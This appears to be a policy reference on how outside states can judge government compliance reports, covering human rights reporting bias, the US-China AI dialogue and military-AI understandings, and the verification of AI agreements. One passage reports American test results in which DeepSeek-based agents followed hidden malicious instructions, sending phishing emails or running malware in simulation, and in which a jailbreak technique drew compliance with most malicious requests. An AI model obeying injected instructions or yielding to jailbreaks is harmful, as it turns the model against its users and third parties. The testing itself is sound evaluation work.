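The closest evidence for real rates, rather than invented ones, comes from a different State Department series, its annual reports to Congress on human rights in other countries. Researchers can compare these with Amnesty International's annual reports, which cover many of the same countries and years.

They do this with the Political Terror Scale, which runs from 1, where the rule of law is secure and torture is rare, to 5, where terror reaches the whole population. Coders score the two organizations' reports separately, as the Political Terror Scale's *Missingness and Comparability of Scores* explains. The difference between the scores for the same country and year roughly measures how differently the two organizations describe that country.

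*How Are These Pictures Different?* (Poe, Carey and Vazquez, 2001) compared human rights scores based on State Department and Amnesty International reports for 1976 to 1995. The scores matched exactly in about 55% of cases. Where they differed, the State Department's tended to be milder. The State Department also tended to favour American allies and trading partners and to be harder on rivals.

A difference between the State Department's reports and Amnesty's does not prove that the State Department is the biased one. In *The Strategic Determinants of U.S. Human Rights Reporting*, Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott (2009) therefore examined how the difference changed when the Cold War ended. This comparison is valid even if Amnesty was consistently too harsh or too lenient, unless its treatment of American allies changed at the same time.

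VoxEU's *Propaganda human rights and US media*, a summary by economists of their own research, reports that Amnesty described US allies and other countries similarly both before and after the end of the Cold War. The State Department reported fewer abuses by allies during the Cold War, but this favouritism disappeared afterwards. The research measured alliance by how often a country voted with the United States at the UN General Assembly on issues that divided Washington and Moscow. In its example, Zaire, President Reagan praised the country's ruler, Mobutu Sese Seko, in 1983 despite international criticism of his record, and the department began to criticize the country's abuses immediately after the Cold War.

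A companion draft, *The Power of Propaganda* (Qian and Yanagizawa, 2009), reports the gap between State Department and Amnesty scores for 110 low- and middle-income countries from 1976 to 2005, excluding the transition years of 1989 to 1991. The State Department's scores were milder than Amnesty's by an average of 0.35 points during the Cold War and harsher by an average of 0.1 points afterwards. These averages cover all the countries, not only allies.

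The draft also includes a sharper test. Ten seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries for two-year terms, and a friendly government is more useful to Washington while it holds one. Qian and Yanagizawa compared countries that had voted with the United States on about 11% of divisive issues to countries that had done so on about 5%. During the Cold War, joining the Council made the department's score milder, relative to Amnesty's, by 0.23 points more for the friendlier group than for the other. The effect began when a country took its seat and ended when it left. There was no effect after the Cold War.

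A shift of 0.23 points is equivalent to roughly one country in four moving a full level on the scale. Actual improvements in human rights are a poor explanation for it, because they would have to begin when a country joined the Council and end when it left. A later paper, *Government Distortion in Independently Owned Media* (Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott 2010), weakens that explanation further by reporting that Amnesty's scores did not respond to the combination of alliance and Council membership.

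The year-by-year estimates for countries joining and leaving the Council are statistically significant only at the 10% level, although the overall estimate is much firmer. The draft reports that 84% of scores are identical, far above the 55% in the earlier study, but elsewhere it calls the same 84% "similar", which may explain part of the gap. Before 1980 the department reported only on countries that received or might receive American aid, so the earliest years in both studies are a selective sample. The two studies also give different impressions of what happened after 1989, but Poe and colleagues had only a few years of data from that period.

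Newspapers did not correct the bias. Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott found that, during the Cold War, a Council seat led to about 40% fewer articles on human rights abuses for a country fairly close to Washington politically than for one less close. They interpret this as government influence on coverage. If an American newspaper reports as little about an ally's abuses as the State Department does, it may not be an independent second source, and a foreign reader who multiplies the two likelihood ratios could count the same evidence twice.

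The human rights studies are only an analogy, because they do not cover the compliance report, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured that report's bias in the same way. Doing so would be difficult. The human rights series has well over a hundred entries a year, and Amnesty writes about most of the same countries, whereas the 2025 compliance report assessed other countries in 14 entries. The IAEA judges some of the same conduct, but the department relies heavily on the agency's findings, so agreement between them would prove little. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate whose findings could be compared with the department's. Readers also need to know how often the department accuses violators and how often it accuses compliant states, and they cannot work out those rates from a score on a five-point scale.

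The direction of the bias may carry over to treaty compliance reports better than its size. If the department was gentler with useful governments when writing about torture, a third state has some reason to suspect that it does the same when writing about treaties. Its silence about a friend would then be weaker evidence of compliance than its silence about a rival. The Russian Foreign Ministry made a similar allegation in 2016, when it complained that Washington had declared itself satisfied with Turkey's conduct under the Open Skies Treaty.

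The bias in the human rights reports also changed over time, so an estimate from one period can mislead in another. When the latest reports appeared in August 2025, Amnesty International USA's *U.S. State Department's Human Rights Report Puts Politics Above Human Rights* (2025) accused the department of a new kind of selectiveness, with whole sections missing for certain countries and other omissions varying arbitrarily between countries. Amnesty is a campaigning organization, but a reader can check for missing sections by comparing editions. NIPNLG's *Comparison Charts of 2023 and 2024 Department of State Human Rights Reports* (2026), which an American immigrants' rights group prepared for asylum lawyers, makes that comparison. It cites press reports from before publication that the department planned to "streamline" the series by removing longstanding criticism of, among other things, harsh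 prison conditions and government corruption. If officials no longer write about prisons anywhere, the absence of criticism has a likelihood ratio of 1, but a reader who had only the new edition could easily take it for good news.

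## What the United States and China have agreed and published on AI

Washington and Beijing each published an account of what their leaders agreed on AI in September 2026, so a foreign ministry can compare two accounts of the same meeting, each from an interested party. It can also read American test results for Chinese AI models, and could reproduce some of those results. None of these documents is a compliance judgment. The two countries have promised each other very little about AI, and the US government's findings on Chinese models concern their abilities, their security and how Chinese firms built them.

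### The dialogue and the incident channel

Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list of results, includes as its seventh item an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents.

The Treasury led the preparations on the American side. Early that month, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since President Trump returned to office, to be led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The two teams met shortly before the summit, during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The American officials who know these talks best therefore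 probably don't draft the State Department's compliance report.

Neither government's text defines "incident". The term might cover any serious accident or attack involving AI, or only cases in which a developer could no longer control its system. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

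An unofficial proposal, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, describes one way such a channel could work. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, misuse by non-state groups and accidental harm across borders. Attacks attributed to a state would be handled elsewhere. The two governments would use the channel routinely so that it worked in an emergency, but its use would be voluntary and involve no enforceable commitments. The proposal excludes other countries to limit competing political agendas. If the real channel follows this model, a third state could learn that the two governments had talked if one of them chose to mention it, but neither would have an obligation whose breach anyone could report.

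The September commitments are political. They appear in a White House fact sheet and a Chinese list of "deliverables and understandings", and the published AI passages do not provide for inspections, data exchanges or reports to anyone else. In the compliance report's terms, Washington could at most accuse Beijing of non-adherence. Even that would be difficult, because a government can hardly cheat on a promise to exchange views, though it could fail to set up a channel or attend a meeting.

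Other countries may still have a good deal at stake in the talks, because they could end up subject to rules they had no part in writing. In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two powers should guard against risks and "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

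### Human control of military AI

The understanding on military AI developed from a narrower one. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. It required nothing new of the United States, because the Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy already required a human "in the loop". Neither government offered the other a way to check its launch procedures.

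The 2026 version is much broader, but there is less published evidence for it. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent described the result on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports three formulations he used: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

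These are different promises. A ship's defence system that fires at an incoming missile without waiting for an officer would break the first promise if nobody took part in the decision to fire. It would probably satisfy the third, which applies only to launching major operations. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved" in the reported remarks. Without a definition, "involved" would cover both a general who approves a list of a thousand targets in ten minutes and one who examines each target for an hour.

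Many autonomous weapons could satisfy both countries' existing policies and still worry a neighbour. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can allow a weapon to choose its own targets after someone has launched it. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons by a set of features that included having no human control throughout their operation and being impossible to stop. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the new understanding would work.

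The Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Both this text and the longer Chinese-language readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), present this as Xi's own remark. The longer readout adds that Trump wanted more cooperation in several fields, including "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. The only agreement it reports between the two leaders is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

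Calling the military understanding a shared statement is generous. Xi's remark is compatible with Bessent's account and may refer to the same conversation, but it covers all AI and commits nobody to a rule about military operations. Bessent also had a reason to make the exchange sound as firm as possible, since he was describing it as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

### The two accounts side by side

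The American record of the September summit is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. The table compares the fact sheet with the Chinese list, and it compares Bessent's account of Shenzhen with the Chinese readouts.

| Subject | US account | Chinese account |
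|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | "Established"; next exchange "by November 2026" | Agreed on its establishment; next exchange "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Name of the technology (September) | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |
| Iran (September) | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honour its commitment not to develop one |
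| Tariffs on $30 billion of goods (September) | Consensus on recommendations for better treatment | An arrangement for reciprocal cuts, with instructions to carry it out |
| American coal (September) | China plans to import at least 10 million tons in both 2027 and 2028 | Not listed |
| Rare earths (September) | Work continues on US concerns about shortages | Not listed |
| Military AI (November) | Humans involved in all major military actions | Xi says AI must stay under human control; nothing on the military |

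The clauses on the dialogue and the channel match almost word for word, apart from the name of the technology. Officials probably negotiated the text, since two governments that dislike adopting each other's language are unlikely to have written such similar sentences independently. The match is good evidence that both governments made the promise but no evidence that either has kept it, because both leaders wanted the summit to look productive.

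Even here the wording differs slightly, since a meeting in October would have satisfied the American version but not the Chinese. Yonhap thought the "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, while *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes an AI-specific dialogue scheduled for November. The Chinese readouts from Shenzhen mention neither the dialogue nor the incident channel, so a third state reading them could not tell whether an official dialogue had taken place that month or whether anyone had yet used the channel.

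The disagreement about the name matters more than the name, because it is a reason for some caution about other agreements that only one side reports. If Xi did agree to say "super intelligence", the Chinese government did not adopt the term. Its September list uses "AI", and its Chinese-language readout in November used the new term for Trump's remarks and the old one for Xi's. Either the White House presented a courtesy as an agreement, or Beijing ignored an agreement. An outsider can establish this from the public texts alone.

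On the Iran clause, the Associated Press wrote that both governments wanted Iran to honour its stated commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. Yonhap reports the White House position as being that Iran can never have one. The Chinese wording relies on Iran's own promise, whereas the American wording would hold even if Iran withdrew it. A foreign ministry with only the Associated Press's second-hand summary would have missed this difference.

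Each government tends to leave out what would be awkward at home or with its partners. The Chinese list mentions neither coal purchases nor rare earths, although Washington was pressing for more rare earth exports. In May, after the leaders' previous summit in Beijing, Fox News reported that the White House account omitted Taiwan, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry had called "the most important issue in China-U.S. relations".

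But a claim that only one side makes can still be true. Fortune (2026) reported that in May the Chinese commerce ministry announced mutual tariff cuts on certain products, while the White House did not mention tariffs. Four months later the cuts appeared in both governments' accounts, though Washington still called them recommendations. It would have been wrong to dismiss the Chinese claim in May because Washington did not repeat it. Similarly, Beijing's omission of the military AI understanding that Bessent described makes it less likely that Beijing regards it as a formal commitment, but does not show that Bessent made it up.

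According to the September list, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If the memorandum is published, outsiders will have another text to compare, perhaps one with definitions.

### American tests of Chinese models

The US government has disclosed far more about Chinese AI models than about its talks with Beijing. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI systems, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* on 30 September 2025. The evaluation compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

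CAISI found that the American models were ahead, most clearly in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best of them solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. It also reported three large differences in security and content:

- When it hid malicious instructions in the material an AI agent was working on, agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware, all in a simulated environment.
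- With a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many narratives of the Chinese Communist Party that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading.

Much of CAISI's evaluation reaches level 3 on the disclosure scale used for the compliance report. Anyone can download the three DeepSeek models, and CAISI ran them on its own servers, so its results did not depend on DeepSeek's cooperation. A foreign laboratory could rerun the public benchmarks and compare scores. It could not repeat some of the other tests, which CAISI had built with other agencies and universities and kept private. Most of the American models were available only through their makers, who can change or withdraw them. Even so, a sceptical government could check far more of this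 evaluation than of any American accusation about biological weapons.

CAISI's scores are more trustworthy than the way they were presented. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results with the claim that "American AI dominates". An evaluator can report every score honestly and still shape the conclusion by choosing what to measure. For example, CAISI tested for Chinese propaganda, whereas a Chinese evaluator would probably have chosen other narratives. The security results show weaknesses in DeepSeek's product, but they do not show that DeepSeek or the Chinese government put them there on purpose. No agreement required DeepSeek to fix them.

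CAISI has since evaluated other Chinese models. Late in 2025 it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. It found the model heavily censored in Chinese and much less so in English. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's technical report had put the gap at roughly three to six months. The estimates came from different tests, and both CAISI and DeepSeek have an interest in the result, but a company has little reason to say it is behind when it is not. A third state could safely conclude that there was a gap and that its size depended on the tests.

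It is hard to show that these evaluations changed any ally's policy. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek in January 2025, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government systems within days. They acted on privacy and security grounds, some eight months before CAISI published anything about the company.

### Accusations of copying

American companies and officials have also accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is a standard technique when the model's owner allows it, but the leading American companies forbid competitors from distilling their models.

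The most detailed public charge came from a company, Anthropic, which said in February 2026 that the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the firms through internet addresses, data about the requests and information from industry partners.

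That is level 2 on the scale. Anthropic named the firms and gave quantities, but outsiders cannot examine the account records. The count also does not show how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models, which only their developers could determine from their training data. Anthropic competes with all three companies and had been arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

In April the White House took up the charge when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memorandum that entities based mainly in China were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. Reuters reported that the State Department had told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. Those governments heard the accusation directly from Washington, as allies had heard about the 9M729 missile. Beijing called the charge groundless. Outsiders could not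 test this flat denial, just as they could not test many Russian replies to the compliance report.

In the interview in which he described the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence. AsiaOne's report gives no model, victim or date. The accusation suggests that the new understanding had not made Washington reluctant to criticize Chinese AI. But criticizing a rival's products carries little risk, so it is weak evidence that Bessent would be equally frank if China broke an agreement he had helped to negotiate.

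### Chinese judgments of American AI

The best-known official Chinese accusation concerns hardware. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It also cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

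The regulator named a product that other countries could buy and examine, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor. By demanding an explanation from Nvidia, it put the burden of proof on the accused, as the State Department did over Russia's old biological weapons programme. Beijing also had a motive for making the accusation at that time, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

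In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a closer counterpart to CAISI's work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested Chinese and American models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, manipulation and uncontrolled self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones and put no model in the red. The laboratory is not a regulator and did not speak for the Chinese government, but it applied the same scale to both countries' models, and its findings offered little basis for accusing the Americans.

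DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models for anyone to download, so CAISI can study them in its own laboratory without asking permission. The leading American companies keep their best models on their own servers, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. A Chinese agency would therefore need the companies' cooperation to study the most capable American models in its own laboratory.

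## What a published compliance report on AI could show other states

If the United States and China agreed to limits on AI, most other countries would depend on the two parties' intelligence services to learn whether the limits held. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a country with weak intelligence services might trust Washington to catch Chinese violations, because that would serve American interests, and trust Beijing to catch American ones. But they also list as a drawback that intelligence services' work is "harder for third parties to verify". Published compliance reports could help with that, though how much would depend on what the two governments had promised.

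Suppose the United States and China had promised to declare all data centres above a certain size, keep each training run below a certain amount of computation, notify each other of serious AI incidents, and keep humans in control of military decisions. The last two promises resemble the existing incident channel and the understanding on military AI. The table sets out what each party could learn about the other and what it could pass on. The last two columns are this reference's inference.

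| Obligation | What the other party could detect | What it could publish | What a third state could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare large data centres | Construction, cooling and power equipment, chip shipments, leaks from staff | Sites, dates, estimated size | Buildings on satellite images; gaps in chip trade records; power data, if utilities share them |
| Limit training runs | Little from outside, much more with equipment inside data centres | A yes or no for each declared site | Whether a released model's size and stated training data fit the limit |
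| Notify incidents | Incidents that reach its own networks, or that staff or journalists reveal | Number, date and type of notifications | Whether the parties' numbers match; whether an incident it suffered is on the list |
| Keep humans in control of military decisions | Orders, exercises, intercepted messages, captured weapons | Its own rules; findings with little evidence | Published doctrine; weapons it has bought |

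### Finding a data centre

Other countries could check the first obligation best, because a large data centre is a building that gives off a lot of heat. Researchers measure its capacity in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the industry standard in 2023 and 2024. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how the visible signs fade as a site gets smaller.

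| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite can see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | A large complex, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Cooling equipment reveals the site because cooling towers are rare on buildings of its size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. In the one open study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a computer program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that.

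Nobody was trying to hide those sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more cautious, even about open sites. It focuses on data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings in cities, and it acknowledges that images cannot show the chips inside. But it also compared images with company announcements about sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee and found inconsistencies, so a third state could use images to test an official declaration as well as an accusation.

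Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at $500 per square kilometre, a foreign ministry that has an address could buy images of the five square kilometres around it for $2,500. Covering all of China, about 9.6 million square kilometres, would cost about $144 million for a single pass at the lowest price. A published location would therefore be very useful to most countries, because they could afford to check a reported site but not to search for hidden ones themselves.

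Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, has shown how much outsiders can learn about AI sites. Its *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* uses satellite images, permits and public disclosures to estimate one American site at 16 megawatts and 20,000 H100-equivalents. Its *Google Omaha* estimates a much larger site at 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents, but labels the likely user "speculative". When images are not enough to locate a site, Epoch's researchers search for documents such as building permits (Epoch AI's *Methodology*). A secretive country would make fewer such documents available. Even with them, the sites Epoch had mapped by November 2025 held only about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide (404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*).

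Better chips will make the search harder. Epoch expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts in 2028. At that ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 4.4 megawatts, well below the size at which the satellite program worked.

Chip trade records can set an upper limit on the number of hidden AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. A third state could then conclude that no hidden cluster has more than about a million chips, but that many could still fill a hundred sites of 10,000 each.

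Power data would help less. A utility can see a steady 10-megawatt load, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have steady loads too. A foreign government also cannot read the utility's records unless the utility cooperates.

A government could also put a data centre under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that such a centre would be easiest to detect during construction, by watching the few companies that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. Finding it afterwards would be much harder, although the repairs that large training runs need might expose it. The cable-laying ships broadcast their positions, so if a compliance report named one, a third state could check where it had been.

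### Training runs, incidents and weapons

A satellite cannot show what a data centre is computing. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues write that even spies and hackers are unlikely to give a state reliable, continuous knowledge of a rival's computations. They judge that rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart write that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often make up for technology that does not exist yet.

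In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, a developer would first declare its code, its data and the resulting model. A secure computer that both sides trust would then repeat randomly chosen parts of the training and compare the results. Power meters and other sensors would show whether the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done, so a secret training run would appear as unexplained activity. The inspectors would need to learn only whether the developer had complied. Many of the necessary devices have yet to be built or properly tested.

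Other countries would then receive a yes or no, which is disclosure level 0. They might get slightly more if one of them hosted the secure computers. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both parties would inspect and guard, perhaps in a country close to neither. Human assessors inside could study sensitive material and send out a single verdict. The proposal mentions raising a flag visible from far outside the building. A third state that saw the flag would know that an assessment had taken place and how it had ended, but it would have to trust the parties that the assessors had seen the right material.

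Outsiders can roughly check how much computation was used to train a released model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, times the number of words or word fragments in its training data. A model with 40 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments would have taken about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, but they usually have to rely on the developer for the amount of data. This check would work better for Chinese companies that release their models than for American ones that do not, and it would miss any model kept secret.

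The limit on training runs determines how much a hidden site matters. Four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If an H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that, then by this reference's calculation 10,000 H100s would exceed the lowest limit in three days and the highest in about eight years. Sites too small for satellites to find are therefore the main danger under the lowest limit, but a third state need not worry much about them under the highest.

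Incidents leave no such physical trace unless they spread. A party could detect an attack on its own networks but would probably not learn that a model had briefly escaped its developer's control in a foreign laboratory. Harack and colleagues compare a duty to share information about AI hazards with the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks, and warn that states have not reported consistently during major health emergencies. They rate a shared system for detecting and handling AI emergencies as only a "maybe", even after five years of work.

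The parties could still usefully publish the number of incident notifications each sent and received. If Washington reported sending six in a year and Beijing reported receiving four, other countries would know that the channel or one of the reports was faulty. Matching totals would show that the two governments agreed on the number of notifications, but not that either had disclosed every incident. If the reports also listed the incidents, a country that had suffered an AI accident originating in the US or China could check whether it was included.

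A promise to keep humans in control of military decisions would be the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues call the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons "very limited" today and expect it to remain "limited" after five years of effort, because such weapons are mobile and armies guard their details. A drone that needs an officer's approval may look the same as one that does not, and a software change could turn one into the other. Governments could publish their rules of approval, and a country that bought a weapon could test its own copy, but the seller's forces might use different software. Other states could therefore learn from a compliance report how the parties said they had met this obligation, but the report would provide very little evidence that those statements were true.

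### An undeclared data centre at four disclosure levels

In this invented example, either country could be the accuser. The agreement requires each party to declare every site with at least 20,000 H100-equivalents. The accuser concludes that the other party has installed about 40,000 in a disused aluminium smelter, where the old power connection hides the new load. The table shows how the entry might read at each disclosure level, with each level adding to the one above it.

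| Level | What the entry states | What a third state gains | What the accuser gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The other party has violated its duty to declare large data centres | The accuser's word | Almost nothing |
| 1 | It runs an undeclared AI data centre in a converted industrial building | A more precise question to ask the accused | That it knows about a converted site |
| 2 | The site is a named smelter, and cooling equipment appeared between March and September | A place to photograph and dates for archived images | Which site it found, and roughly when |
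| 3 | Coordinates, three dated commercial images, 20 cooling units of 2 megawatts each, and the resulting estimate | A measurement it can repeat and dispute | Which visible sign exposed the site |

A third state gains most from the step to level 2. Once it knows the site's location, it can buy its own images and count the cooling units without trusting anyone else's photographs. At level 3 it can also test the estimate. Twenty units of 2 megawatts could cool 40 megawatts of equipment, or about 40,000 H100-equivalents. If a quarter of the units were spares, the figure would be 30,000, still over the limit. If 11 of the 20 were spares, it would be 18,000, and the site would not have to be declared.

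How much the accuser loses by publishing depends on how it found the smelter. If analysts noticed the cooling units in commercial images, publishing those images does little harm, apart from teaching the other party to hide its cooling next time. If an employee revealed the site, even level 2 could endanger that person. The accuser could publish images and leave the employee out, but the other party might wonder why anyone had been looking at an old smelter.

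No version of the entry proves that the building contains AI chips. The heat could come from a cryptocurrency mine, and some mines in the United States draw up to 500 megawatts. Shipping records could help, though they might expose whoever supplied them. The accused party could settle the matter by letting inspectors in, but a government might refuse in order to protect an ordinary military computer.

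The images also would not show whether the government ordered the site or a company built it secretly. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory, so that a failure to report counts against them. A careful entry would give a separate confidence level for each point. The accuser might be almost certain that the smelter was a large data centre, think it probable that the chips were for AI, and make no judgment about who had approved it.

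A reassuring entry needs just as much care. "No undeclared data centres found" means little unless the government also reports what it could have found. Suppose it would detect 90% of hidden sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents but only 30% of those between 10,000 and 100,000, never made false accusations and always reported what it found. A reader who initially put the chance of a hidden site at 10% for each size would lower that estimate to about 1% for the larger size but only to about 7% for the smaller. These detection rates are illustrative, but a government could publish its own estimates without naming a satellite or a source. This would tell its rival roughly how small a site had to be to escape notice, but the rival could probably guess that from open research.

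### Designing the report

The seven choices below are this reference's proposals, except where a source is named. They can make governments more willing to report accurately and make their reports easier to check, but learning what neither government knows would require inspections or better sensors.

If two governments can each choose what to publish and when, outsiders cannot tell a clean record from one with problems that both prefer to ignore. A legal duty to publish addresses this if it covers findings of compliance and uncertainty as well as accusations. The US law on arms control reports does not require publication, so the AI agreement itself would have to. For each obligation, each party would state that the other had complied, that the other had not complied, or that it could not tell.

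Fixed publication dates make it harder to hold back an accusation until a convenient moment, and make a missing report obvious. Annual reports would be too infrequent for data centres, which can open in stages over months. Quarterly reports on sites and incidents, with a longer annual judgment on compliance, would fit better.

Agencies within one government often disagree, as American agencies did over the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak, and a report that gives only the agreed text hides this. The report could record dissent by letting an intelligence agency add a sentence stating its own confidence in the finding. But officials may soften or drop a dissent if they know a rival will read it.

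Charges can also disappear from one edition to the next without explanation. A rule could require the reporting state to keep listing each open question until it could explain how the matter ended. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to ambiguous evidence, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation and more intrusive checks to a temporary shutdown of the suspect computers. The report could give the stage each question had reached and the date of the latest evidence. The date would keep readers from mistaking an old suspicion, such as the American one about Burma, for a new one.

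If one government publishes first, the other can shape its report as a reply, as Moscow did with its counter-reports. Publishing simultaneously would make each side commit to its judgments before seeing the other's. The parties could do this with a cryptographic commitment, a tool that Harack and colleagues describe for checking AI training. Each government would publish a short code calculated from its finished report, then release the text a day later. Anyone could recalculate the code to confirm that the text had not changed. Both governments would publish replies a month later, since two opposed informants reveal more when they can answer each other. They could still agree beforehand to leave something out.

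**Private briefings for third states**, like those NATO allies received about the 9M729 missile, let a government share evidence that is too sensitive to publish. An AI agreement could require each party to brief a group of third states, half of them chosen by the other party. An endorsement from Brazil or Indonesia would carry weight with readers who discount one from Britain. A party accusing the other of a violation would show this group less than it would show close allies, because a member might pass the evidence on.

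The last choice, **lodging data with an outside body**, addresses the problem that readers cannot check either government themselves. The parties could deposit declarations, images and incident notices with that body, sealed if necessary, so that nobody could rewrite them after a dispute began. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) examines the IAEA's nuclear inspection methods one by one as possible models. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* reports that the UN's Scientific Advisory Board has also looked at ways to confirm facts about AI systems independently without exposing confidential information. Harack and colleagues mention a lighter arrangement, used against money laundering, in which countries send experts to assess one another.

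Even with an outside body, states would still need national reports. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A depository for AI would likewise know what the parties had declared, but would depend on others to tell it about anything they had not declared.

### Objections and replies

Companies and armed forces will object that reporting exposes their secrets, but the objection is weaker for reports on buildings than for reports on computations. Baker and colleagues regard information about who owns large computing sites as less sensitive than records of what the sites do, since knowing a site's address does not help a competitor build a better model. An enemy could use the address to target the site, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.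 For computations, Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. Such tools may satisfy the two parties, but they do less for a third state, which sees neither the secrets nor the tools and has to trust both governments' statements that the tools worked.

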